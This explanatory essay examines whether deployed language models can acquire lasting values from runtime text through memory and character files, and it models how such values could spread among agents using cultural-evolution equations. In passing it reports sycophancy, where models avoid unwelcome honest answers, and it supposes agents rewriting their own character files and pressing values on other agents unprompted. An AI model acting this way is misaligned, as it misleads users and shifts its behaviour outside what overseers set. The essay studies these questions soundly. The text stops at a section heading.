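# Can deployed language models acquire new values from the text they read?

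## What it would mean for a deployed model to acquire a value

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer trains it on a vast body of writing, trains it further to behave as a helpful assistant, and then releases it. Once deployed, meaning that people are using it, the model continues to read new text, such as reports users paste in, web pages returned by search tools, and messages from other models. Runtime exposure is all the text a model reads after training, while its internal settings stay fixed.

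Tests before release are a good guide to a model's later behavior only if that behavior stays roughly the same. Reading a document changes what a model does in the short run, which is why people give it one. It is harder to tell whether reading can also give the model a new value that lasts, applies to subjects the text didn't cover, and perhaps spreads to other models. Answering that requires some knowledge of how a deployed model works and a definition of "value" strict enough to exclude mere obedience or politeness.

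### Weights and the context window

What a model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Ordinary use does not change them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployed model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. A chatbot can refer to an earlier question only because the software around the model sends it the earlier conversation again with each new message.

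A model's context window is the text it can take into account when it writes its next output. This includes the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the model's own replies. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, compares the window to working memory, as distinct from training data. The window has a limited size, and a new conversation begins with the same weights but none of the old text. While text is in the window, it can change the model's behaviour a good deal, an effect researchers call in-context learning.

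Many deployed models now work as agents, taking actions with tools, often over many steps. Van Duijn and colleagues define such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it the results of its actions and manages its files. The files matter most to whether a model can acquire values, because text saved in them remains available after it leaves the context window.

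### Where text outlasts the window

When a task outgrows the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary so that the agent can keep working. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, Claude writes the summary, so the model's own output determines what stays in the context. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a study by Zahn and Chana, which found that compaction erased 60% of facts and silently dropped constraints on behaviour. A summary could therefore lose a rule that the user set and keep an opinion from a web page, or the reverse.

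A memory file is a file an agent writes and later reads back, so that information outlasts one session. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window, then loads the instruction files people have written for it and the notes it has written for itself. The model treats these as context, and nothing forces it to comply with them. Teams share a project's instruction file along with its code, so one line in the file can reach the agents of everyone who works on the project.

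Some agents also have a file that defines their character. In the open-source framework OpenClaw, this file is called SOUL.md. It covers personality, values and communication style, and the agent reads it at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starting text for the file, tells the agent that it wakes up fresh each session and that "These files *are* your memory." The agent may rewrite the file as it learns who it is, provided it tells the user. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* lists companion files for facts about the user, rules of behaviour and long-term memory.

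Text also survives in places that nobody set up as memory. An agent may leave a comment in shared code, or post a page that a search tool later retrieves for another agent. A company may also collect a model's conversations and train on them. This last route does change the weights, and it can be fast. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, described a system that turned users' interactions into training signal and produced a new version of its model every five hours.

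### Values and what resembles them

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. A value is a disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, shown in choices as well as statements. This definition doesn't require a model to feel anything. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and readers who doubt that a program can value anything may likewise read "value" as "quasi-value" throughout.

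A change of belief can look like a change of value. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief to language agents. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Because each definition depends on the other, a single action cannot show which of the two has changed. Suppose an agent stops recommending a steakhouse after reading an essay. It may now give weight to the lives of cattle, or it may now believe that the kitchen is dirty and care about the diners' health as much as before. Correcting the claim about the kitchen would distinguish the two cases, because an agent that stopped only for that reason should start recommending the steakhouse again.

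Beliefs, at least, can be measured to some extent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the remaining answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. In some settings, an experimenter who wants to show that a model has acquired a new value can therefore check whether its beliefs changed instead.

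Following an instruction is easier to recognise. A model told to book vegetarian restaurants does so because it already generally did what users asked. But instructions can be implicit. A user who pastes in an essay against meat and then asks for a dinner booking has arguably hinted that the restaurant should be vegetarian.

Agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to screen out because it affects what models choose as well as what they say. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice of questions to answer, and all 20 avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. A shift caused by sycophancy should depend on the user's opinion. If the same essay moves the model when the user seems to admire it, but not when the user seems to think it silly, the model is responding to the user's opinion.

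Role-play is the most contentious of these cases. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as playing a part, so that people could use ordinary psychological words without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. The part is the persona, the character a model is presenting at a given moment. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against the view that such characters are mere projections in the user's mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a newer view in which the helpful assistant is itself a persona that training has made the default. If so, the fact that a model was playing a role is a weak reason to dismiss the values it showed, since its everyday values also belong to a role. A passing role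 can still be recognised in practice, because the character's preferences should disappear once the model is told that the story is over and given real work.

### Four tests

Four tests sort these cases, and each asks something different of the evidence.

The action test is whether the change appears in actions as well as statements, since statements alone are poor evidence. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared what six models said they valued with the actions they chose in concrete situations and found substantial gaps. The gap persisted across the 4,941 scenarios of *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), even when models reasoned explicitly about values first, though the "actions" there were lines of dialogue. Some of the gap comes from how researchers word the answer options. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), statements matched forced choices much better once models could answer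 neutrally when stating their values. When they could also answer neutrally in the concrete cases, many just picked "Depends", and the match fell to zero or below. Wang and colleagues have the better design because their models had to carry out whichever task they picked. Several models still strongly favoured an option for its position on the page, so the researchers had to randomise the order.

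The reach test is whether the change extends to topics the text did not mention. An instruction applies only to the cases it covers, but a value should affect the model's behavior wherever the thing valued is at stake, including in situations that no author had in mind.

The removal test checks for persistence, which means that the change survives after the text is removed. Experimenters need to define removal carefully. They can wipe everything, including files, which tests the model alone, or delete only the original text and keep the agent's own notes, which tests the agent as a working system. The second version is invalid if the notes copy out the text, because the agent could still read it.

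The passing-on test is whether the model passes the change on to others without being asked. It differs somewhat from the other tests because passing something on is neither necessary for having a value nor proof of it. People hold plenty of values in private, and a model can forward a chain letter without favouring anything in it. The test is still useful for telling whether a value could spread or will stay in the model that acquired it.

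None of the four can be applied to a single answer. Models generate text partly at random, so the evidence has to come from running the same model many times with and without the text and comparing how often a behavior occurs.

### An essay against eating meat

Suppose an office agent that helps with bookings and correspondence is searching for something else when it reads an essay that argues against eating meat because farm animals suffer. The agent then has to choose a restaurant for a team dinner, and nobody has mentioned diet. If it picks a meat-free restaurant in 10 runs out of 100 without the essay and in 40 with it, the essay has changed how the agent acts. The shift is stronger evidence of a new value if it persists when the meat-free restaurant is farther away or more expensive, and when the user has said how much she likes steak.

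Next, a warehouse manager asks whether it is right to kill mice with glue traps, which work slowly but cost less than quicker traps. The essay doesn't mention mice or warehouses. If the agent now gives more weight to the animals' pain, the change extends beyond food to the principle behind the essay. A question unrelated to animal welfare, such as whether to keep a colleague's secret, is a useful control. If the agent becomes sterner there too, it may have adopted the persona of a moral essayist.

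Suppose the session ends and a new one opens without the essay. If every file has been wiped, the weights and input are the same as before, so the old rates should return. If the agent's notes remain, the outcome depends on what it wrote and where. "The user is vegetarian", listed among the facts about the user, is a false belief. "Book meat-free restaurants", listed among the rules, is an instruction. "I care about what animals go through", written in the character file, is the closest to a value, provided that the agent's later choices are consistent with it.

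Finally, the agent writes to another agent that is handling the seating. It may add that the other agent should avoid meat in its own bookings, even though this has no bearing on the seating. Whether the second agent adopts this value is a separate question, and answering it would require running the same tests on that agent from the start.

| | Compliance | Temporary shift | Acquired value |
|---|---|---|---|
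| Picking a restaurant | Meat-free because the user asked for it | Meat-free more often, with no request | Meat-free more often, with no request and at some cost |
| The mouse-trap question | Same answer as before | More weight on the mice while the essay is in the window | More weight on the mice |
| New session, essay gone | Usual choices return, unless a saved instruction applies | Usual choices return | Both changes remain |
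| Writing to another agent | Mentions diet only if the booking requires it | May bring up the essay while it is in view | May urge the other agent to avoid meat, in later sessions too |

Real results will not fit neatly into the columns. An agent might keep choosing meat-free restaurants for weeks but never consider mice. It would then have acquired a habit about restaurants, which is too narrow to be the value in the essay.

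### Can anything with fixed weights acquire a value?

One could object that a deployed model cannot acquire values from reading at all. If the weights never change, the model would respond to any given input with the same probabilities on its last day of service as on its first. A model that avoids steakhouses after reading an essay was always disposed to avoid them after reading that essay. On this view, the essay brought out a disposition that training had put there and did not add a new one.

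The premise holds for most deployed models, but frequently retrained models are an exception. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes another. Jiajun Fan and colleagues built a language model that adjusts its own weights, and tested it by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair. The objection still needs an answer for the models where the premise holds.

A deployed model might acquire a value without any change to its weights. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers denies that people talk to the abstract model, partly because models do not change over time, whereas a running instance changes during a conversation. Smolin and Wilder found something similar for beliefs, which shifted meaningfully as a model reasoned through a case. One could therefore say that an instance acquires a value during a single conversation, and that the value is lost when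 the conversation ends. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects even this, because he holds that little besides the transcript links one step of a conversation to the next, too little for any lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward many internal signals from everything it has already processed. On either view, a value that lasts only as long as the conversation is, for practical purposes, a temporary shift.

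The better answer includes the agent's stored files. What an agent does depends on its weights, its stored files and the current request. The objection is correct about the weights, but the files change, and a change in them can alter the response to every later request. *Memento-Skills* (2026) accepts the sceptic's premise that with fixed weights all adaptation must come from the input, but concludes that the agent needs a memory to supply that input. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It does not count a frozen model with a temporary context as a continual learner, although it recognises that agents can retain information through external memory.

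Tablan and colleagues tested this arrangement. Their agents attempted 97 banking customer-service tasks four times each, with frozen weights and a memory store that began empty. After a failure, the agent saw the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule. For one model, Mistral Large, this raised the success rate to 2.6 times that of an agent without the store. The store also helped a different model that read it, so part of the gain was in the text rather than in either model's weights. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The rules concerned bank procedure, so the experiment establishes a lasting change in what an agent can do, but not in what it favours.

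A file could be part of the agent or only something the agent consults. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow an argument from Chalmers and Andy Clark, who held that a notebook somebody reliably consults can serve as memory and should count as part of that person's thinking. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) adds that the store must be fast. One that answers in about 100 microseconds inside the agent's own process can qualify if the agent's working loop consults it, while one that takes 110 milliseconds over a network remains an external tool. For values, reliability seems more important than speed. A character file that loads at the start of every session can always influence what the agent does, whereas Tablan and colleagues' agents had to decide to search their store. A concern for animals kept in such a store would hardly count as a concern, because it would operate only when the agent looked it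 up.

An agent with such a file is sometimes just obeying it. If the owner writes "choose meat-free restaurants" in the instruction file, the agent follows that instruction in each session and has not acquired a value. But if the agent, unprompted, writes a concern for animals into its character file after reading the essay, and later sessions act on it when dealing with mousetraps as well as when choosing dinner, then the model and its files together have a disposition they lacked before. The weights have not changed, and anyone can remove the value by deleting the line from the file.

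## Models of how ideas are copied, from the study of cultural evolution

An agent that saves a concern for animals and urges it on other agents is passing on an idea, as people often do. Researchers of cultural evolution study how ideas, habits and techniques spread through a population, using mathematics drawn in good part from genetics. Buskes (2016), in *Light Will Be Thrown*, credits 1981 work by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman with helping to establish that genes and culture evolve together. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson added in 1985 that culture has its own inheritance channel, through imitation and language. The models that grew out of this work give numerical predictions, so experimenters can use them to investigate both whether an idea is spreading and why.

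### Random copying and content bias

Let p be the share of a population that holds some idea, such as "avoid meat", and let p′ be the share after one round of copying. In unbiased copying, everyone copies a person picked at random. Each person therefore holds the idea afterwards with probability p, so on average p′ = p.

Luck still matters in a small population, because an idea can lose its last few holders by accident. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* that if nobody invents anything new, chance alone eventually leaves everyone with the same variant. Researchers call this drift and treat it as the null hypothesis. It may account for fashions in baby names, pottery decoration and dog breeds. So a population can come to share a variant without having preferred it.

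A transmission bias is any regular tendency to copy some ideas or behaviours rather than others. Content bias means copying an idea more readily because of what it says. Its equation is

p′ = p + B·p(1 − p)

where B is the strength of the bias, from −1 to 1, with negative values for ideas that put people off. The term p(1 − p) comes from chance meetings. If everyone meets one random other person, a share p(1 − p) of the population consists of people without the idea who meet someone with it, and these are the only people the idea can gain. An equal share consists of holders who meet non-holders, and these are the people it can lose. B is the rate of conversion in the first group minus the rate in the second.

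Suppose that 10% of people avoid meat and B is 0.3. After one round, the share is p′ = 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.127, or 12.7%. If B stays at 0.3, the share passes one half in the eighth round. The share follows an S-shaped curve over time. It grows slowly at first, because few people have met someone who avoids meat, and slowly again at the end, because few people are left to convert.

An S-shaped rise in adoption over time is the usual finding in a literature of more than 3,000 studies, on subjects from hybrid corn to bottle-feeding. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, showed that if people only tried things for themselves and kept what worked, adoption would instead be fastest on the first day and slow down from there. He concluded that biased copying is the main force in the spread of new behaviour. However, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016),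 in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, remark that an S-shaped curve is no longer a reliable sign of social learning.

### Conformist bias and the tipping point

Conformist bias means copying the majority at a rate higher than its share of the population. If 60% of a group does something, a conformist in this sense has a more than 60% chance of doing it too. In everyday usage, and often in psychology, "conformity" also covers people who copy at random, since they too side with the majority most of the time.

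Boyd and Richerson's equation for conformist bias is

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. The new factor, 2p − 1, is negative when fewer than half of the population hold the idea, zero at exactly half, and positive above it. With p = 0.1 and D = 0.3, the share falls to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.09 × (−0.8) = 0.078. A content bias of the same strength raised it to 0.127.

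The equation assumes that each learner looks at three people. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* gives the probabilities. The learner adopts the idea if all three people hold it and doesn't if none do. If two hold it, the learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3 instead of 2/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. Adding these probabilities, each weighted by how often its case occurs, gives the equation. When D is 1, the learner always goes with the majority of the three.

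A sample of three is a poor guide to what most people do, which limits how strong the effect can be. Even at D = 1, the equation never puts the chance of adoption more than ten percentage points above or below p. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that individuals can be surprisingly good at detecting a narrow majority, which makes the chance of adoption rise steeply around p = 1/2, and that the equation cannot produce such a steep rise. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a formula that can produce one. It raises each option's share to a power f, then divides by the sum of the raised shares. With f = 2 and a 60% majority, the chance of copying the majority is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Even with f = 1.1, whichever trait starts out more common eventually takes over the population.

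*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a version of conformity that favours any variant whose share exceeds one divided by the number of variants. The threshold is therefore one half only when there are two variants. In a test with five possible answers it is 20%, so an answer with 30% support would gain.

Most ideas face both biases at once. Adding them gives

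p′ = p + p(1 − p)[B + D(2p − 1)]

and the idea grows whenever the bracket is positive. The bracket is zero at the tipping point

p* = (1 − B/D)/2

With B = 0.1 and D = 0.3, p* is one third. An idea held by 30% of the population falls to 29.6% in the next round, while one held by 40% rises to 41%. When an idea is very rare, 2p − 1 is close to −1 and the bracket is close to B − D, so the idea can spread only if B exceeds D. So an appealing idea can fail in a conformist population just because too few people held it at the start.

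Henrich derived an equivalent threshold and compared it with government schemes that pay people to adopt an innovation, which often become self-sustaining once 20 to 30% of potential adopters have joined. In the equation above, a tipping point in that range means that B is between 40 and 60% of D. Conformity would also explain why hybrid corn took nine years to reach a fifth of the farmers in two Iowa communities and only six more to reach 99%.

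### Prestige and payoff

People also choose whom to copy. Prestige bias means copying people who have high status, and payoff bias means copying what appears to have succeeded or been rewarded. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains prestige bias as a by-product of payoff bias. It argues that natural selection favoured learners who could identify the most successful people and copy them. These learners gained more time with the people they had chosen by deferring to them. Others could then find someone worth copying more easily by looking at who received deference.

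The shortcut can lead people to copy irrelevant traits. In Henrich's example, fans of the basketball player Michael Jordan would wear his cologne or shave their heads as he did, although neither had much to do with how well he played. Payoff bias can go wrong in a similar way. *Model 4*, a lesson in an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, notes that a person's success may not come from the trait that others copy. For example, a rich farmer may owe his harvest to good soil, but his neighbours may start using the same almanac.

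The same equation covers both biases. If holders of an idea have higher status or better results than other people, that advantage is included in B, and the idea spreads exactly as it would if people liked its content. If status and success are unrelated to who holds the idea, neither bias changes p on average. A rise in p is therefore not enough to tell whether the idea is spreading because of its content, its holders' status or their results.

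### Telling the biases apart

In *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014), Fay, Tamariz and colleagues tried to identify biases from such records after the fact. They analysed an experiment in which groups of eight people communicated concepts such as "soap opera" using only drawings, changing partners until everyone had played with everyone else. One group began with a bar of soap and a musical note, a television, a shower and a heart, and within four rounds all eight were drawing some version of the soap and the note. The researchers fitted models to 64 such histories. Drift was enough to explain 28% of them. Content bias alone accounted for 23%, a bias for or against a partner's drawings for 16%, and both together for 14%. In the remaining 19%, some bias was clearly present, but the researchers could not tell which from the data. They had every drawing in order,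 a better record than anyone is likely to have of agents at work in a company. In the best-fitting models, people also kept their own earlier drawings until they met a better one, a tendency that cannot be detected just by counting the majority.

An easier method is to set the conditions and measure the response. Suppose an agent has to choose one of two restaurants, one of them meat-free, after seeing what ten other agents chose. The experimenter varies how many of the ten chose the meat-free one and plots the agent's own rate of choosing it against that number. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) call this plot an acquisition curve in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, to distinguish it from a curve of adoption over time. Unbiased copying gives a straight diagonal line. Content bias gives an arch that stays above that line, or below it if the agent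 dislikes the meat-free option. Conformist bias gives an S-shaped curve that crosses the line at the point where half of the ten chose the meat-free restaurant.

| Bias | Adoption after 3 of 10 examples | Adoption after 7 of 10 examples | Effect of changing only the source's status | Effect of changing only the reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased copying | 30% | 70% | None | None |
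| Content bias, B = 0.3 | 36% | 76% | None | None |
| Conformist bias, D = 0.3 | 27% | 73% | None | None |
| Prestige bias | 30% if all sources have equal status | 70% if all sources have equal status | Higher status raises adoption | None |
| Payoff bias | 30% if all reported results are equal | 70% if all reported results are equal | None | Better results raise adoption |

Two mirrored conditions are enough to separate content bias from conformity. Content bias raises both figures equally, so their average goes above 50% while the gap between them stays at 40 points. Conformity widens the gap to 45 points but leaves the average at 50%. If both are present, the average measures B and the gap measures D.

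Real agents will not fit the equations this neatly. The equations assume that an agent never picks an option missing from its examples, but an agent with its own preferences sometimes will. The experimenter therefore also needs to know how often the agent picks the meat-free restaurant when it is shown no examples.

There has been a long dispute, mostly about animals, over whether an S-shaped acquisition curve proves conformity. In a well-known case, researchers trained a few great tits to open a puzzle box by sliding its door left or right, and other birds disproportionately adopted whichever technique was more common around them. Acerbi and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 individuals and obtained S-shaped curves without conformity, both when everyone preferred the same one of two variants and when everyone copied at random from the same five individuals.

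Smaldino and colleagues reran the code and showed that the first result was an artefact. Every run had started with an even split between the variants, and the favoured one then spread. The upper half of the curve therefore came from runs favouring one variant and the lower half from runs favouring the other, and together they resembled an S. The second result held, but only with about five demonstrators or fewer in a population of up to 100. In *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) accepted some refinements but maintained that their findings were still relevant. Smaldino and colleagues have the stronger argument on content bias, because p + B·p(1 − p) cannot cross the diagonal between 0 and 1. The same artefact could appear if researchers pool results from ideas that a model likes and ideas that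 it dislikes. The limit of about five demonstrators matters only when researchers have to infer from a whole population what each member saw, so an experimenter who sets the number of examples for each agent avoids it.

An agent that reasons carefully from evidence can also look like a conformist. Suppose that the agent has no view of its own and believes that each of ten others picks the better restaurant 60% of the time, independently. If seven chose one restaurant and three the other, the odds in favour of the first are (0.6/0.4)⁴, about 5 to 1. The agent should be 84% confident in the first restaurant, well above the 70% who chose it, even if it has no desire to fit in. It has changed its belief about the restaurants, but its values may be exactly the same as before. To distinguish this reasoning from conformity, the experimenter could say that the ten others had all copied their answer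 from one source. An agent that reasons from evidence should then mostly disregard the majority, whereas one that simply follows the majority should still follow it.

People associate status with success, so a description of one often implies the other. Calling a source "award-winning", for example, implies that its methods work. The usual remedy is to vary the two separately, so that some agents read about an admired source with poor results and others about an obscure source with good ones. Prestige bias would favour the admired source, while payoff bias would favour the one with good results. Another useful check is to give the source irrelevant expertise. If a famous chess player's opinion of glue traps sways the agent as much as a vet's does, the agent is responding to fame. If payoff information sways the agent, the cause may again be a belief about how to achieve goals it already had.

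### Chains of learners

Ideas often change as they are copied. The equations so far leave this out, because in them a person either has an idea or lacks it, and copying never alters it. In iterated learning, a learner sees some examples, guesses the rule behind them and produces new examples from that guess, which the next learner has to interpret in turn. The standard example is language, which children learn from people who learned it the same way.

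Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Their learners follow Bayes' rule,

P(h|d) = P(d|h)·P(h)/P(d)

where h is a hypothesis, such as a language, and d is the data the learner has seen. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any data. P(d|h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, P(d) is the overall probability of the data, and P(h|d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. Each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. A learner that is 70% sure of a language speaks it 70% of the time.

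As the chain lengthens, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges on its prior probability, whatever the first message was. The proof relies on the prior reproducing itself from one link to the next. If learners at one link hold hypotheses in the proportions of the prior, they produce messages in the proportions it implies, and the next learners, inferring hypotheses from those messages, end up with the same proportions. Intuitively, chains that start elsewhere drift toward the prior because it acts at every link, while the first message enters only once.

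In Griffiths and Kalish's example, learners choose between two languages and give the first a prior probability of 0.6. Half of what people say fits both languages, and speakers make mistakes 5% of the time. If the first speaker uses the second language, the chance that a learner speaks the first language rises from 0 to 0.36, 0.50 and 0.56 over the next three links in the chain. If the first speaker uses the first language, the chance falls from 1 to 0.76, 0.66 and 0.63. After half a dozen links, the starting language makes almost no difference. The chain continues to switch between the languages, with about 40% of learners speaking the second at any time.

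The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. With the same ambiguity and error rate, 95% of them end up speaking the first language for any prior on that language between 0.5 and 0.95. A slight preference can thus produce near-unanimity, and an observer who inferred the strength of the preference from the result would greatly overestimate it.

Both results require that all learners have the same prior and that there is some ambiguity or error. If the two languages have nothing in common and nobody makes mistakes, each learner recovers the previous one's language perfectly and the first speaker's choice lasts for ever. The prior need not be inborn. Griffiths and Kalish use the term for everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including limits on memory and what the learner knows from other subjects. Kalish (2007) reports a test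 in which each person learned the relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. The answers moved towards the learners' own biases along the chain, as predicted.

Chains can therefore be misleading evidence that a value has spread. If every chain ends in a plea for kindness to animals, the learners may already have been inclined to write one. Researchers can test this by starting some chains from a neutral text and others from a hostile one. If all of them end in the same plea, it came from the learners' prior, and the opening message had no lasting effect on them.

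### Selection or attraction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that most of culture works more like these chains than like the copying equations. In 1996 he set out the idea of cultural attraction, the drift of retold ideas towards forms that people find easy or natural to reconstruct. Somebody who hears a folktale rebuilds it from what they remember and what they expect of a folktale, and the rebuilt versions cluster around a standard one. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) built software for running both kinds of process with language models. Their paper, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, describes two schools. The Californian school, which includes Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, explains cultural change by selection among variants that people copy fairly faithfully. The Parisian school, which follows Sperber, explains it by the way people transform what they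 pass on.

Sperber's objection to the Californians is that people copy ideas badly, and selection seems to need good copies. Henrich and Boyd (2002) answered that individuals don't need to copy accurately. In one of their models, individuals copy very inaccurately and the population still preserves its ideas. This could happen if learners combine several examples. For instance, a learner who misreads each example 20% of the time, but looks at nine and goes with the majority, gets the idea right 98% of the time.

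In the first formal model of attraction, Henrich and Boyd (2002) found that selection alone determines the final outcome when both attraction and selection are at work. Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, traced this result to the model's assumption that attraction is deterministic. They argued that both forces affect the outcome if attraction is probabilistic.

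A small addition to the content-bias equation shows what is at stake. Suppose that readers prefer a strict version of an idea ("never eat meat") to a mild one ("eat less meat"), but that a fraction m of the strict copies turn mild in the retelling. The share holding the strict version then follows

p′ = (1 − m)[p + B·p(1 − p)]

If B is 0.1 and m is zero, the strict version takes over completely, as selection predicts. If one strict copy in 20 turns mild, the strict version levels off at about 47%. If one in ten does, it dies out, even though readers still prefer it whenever they see both. The dispute is thus partly about how often copies change compared with how strong people's preferences are, and the answer could be different for jokes than for recipes. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) take roughly this view in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, where they describe culture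 as a process of attraction that amounts to selection only under certain circumstances.

Experiments can separate the effect of retelling a text from the effect of choosing between versions. In a transmission chain, each participant receives one text from one predecessor, so nobody chooses between versions and any steady change must come from the retelling. To isolate choice, experimenters can give participants several fixed texts and let them forward one unaltered.

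### How well the models fit language models

Copies of one language model come closer than people do to meeting the chain result's strictest assumption, that all learners share the same prior, because the copies have the same weights. But agents' instructions and stored files differ, and a mixture of models from different companies has no single prior to converge on. An agent's character file begins as a message, but once the agent loads it at every session, it acts at every step, as a prior does. A sentence in that file should therefore have far more influence on a long chain than the same sentence in the opening text.

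Shared weights also make a majority less informative. Ten copies of a model that agree may all be making the same mistake, so an agent that treats them as ten independent sources will be much too confident.

Forgetting departs further from the theory. The copying equations assume that people keep an idea until they pick up another, but an agent without stored notes loses everything when its session ends. The equation for mutating copies also covers forgetting if m is the fraction of agents reset each round. A rare idea grows only if (1 − m)(1 + B) is greater than 1. With B = 0.3, it dies out once resets reach about 23% of agents per round, even if agents find it persuasive. Memory files lower the effective rate of forgetting, so they could sustain an idea that would otherwise disappear.

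Agents can also copy text perfectly and effortlessly. This removes the ambiguity and error on which the chain result depends, so a line copied from file to file can last as long as the first speaker's language does among learners who make no mistakes. When an agent summarizes a text, however, it has to reconstruct what it read, and attraction can affect the result. An idea might therefore change in the parts of a system where agents summarize it but not in those where they copy it.

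Perfect copying also makes p harder to interpret, because an agent can pass on text without favouring anything in it. If p is the share of agents whose files contain the sentence "I care about what animals go through", it could reach 100% without changing which mouse trap any agent chooses.

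## How text in the context window changes what a model does

Some text doesn't affect a model's choices, but a few lines can also change its answers on subjects those lines never mention. Two accounts of in-context learning try to explain these effects. In the Bayesian account, a model uses text as evidence of what kind of document or character it is continuing. In the weight-change account, text acts like a small, temporary adjustment to the model's weights. Both could be true, since the first describes what a model infers and the second describes the arithmetic inside it. But they seem to have different implications for values. If text only helps a model identify a character, the character's values were already there, whereas an adjusted model might have new ones.

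### Text as evidence about a character

During training, a model predicts how documents continue, which is easier once it has worked out what sort of document it is reading. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that in-context learning grows out of this skill. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large language model, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The examples suggest a pattern common in short biographies, where nationality follows the name, and the model carries the pattern on. Its prediction is an average over every concept c that might lie behind the text:

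p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

As examples accumulate, nearly all the probability moves to one concept. The learners in Griffiths and Kalish's chains also used Bayes' rule, and the prior represented whatever a learner brought to the task.

The theory explains how text could select an existing concept, but it cannot settle whether reading creates values. Xie and colleagues proved their result for an idealised kind of text, and they assumed that the model had already learned the concept behind the prompt in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

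Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula for personas. Let o be the odds that the model assigns to a persona, meaning the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. Then

log o = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of examples in the context that fit the persona. The constant b is the log odds before any examples, which training has set. γ measures how much evidence the examples carry, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The last term covers steering, in which researchers change the model's internal signals directly, and is zero in ordinary use.

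Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability of a persona that puts animals first, so b is about −4.6, and let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Four examples raise the log odds to −2.6, a probability of 7%. Sixteen examples give 36%, 25 give 60% and 64 give 97%. The persona becomes more likely than not at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is about 21 examples. Had the model started at 10% instead of 1%, five would have been enough. An experimenter who tried only four examples on the first model would wrongly conclude that such text hardly affects it. The curve is also S-shaped, so a model that is inferring a character could pass for a conformist in an experiment that varies how many earlier agents made a choice.

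To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then asked whether a new statement was something the model would say. The formula's predictions for results left out of the fitting had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. A version of the model with 70 billion weights followed the same formula but needed only a few examples. This is strong evidence for the shape of the curve, but the researchers had to estimate the constants from each model's behaviour, so the formula can't be used to predict how many examples an untested persona will need. The experiment also doesn't address the action test, because it measured only what the model said about itself.

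### Text as a temporary change of weights

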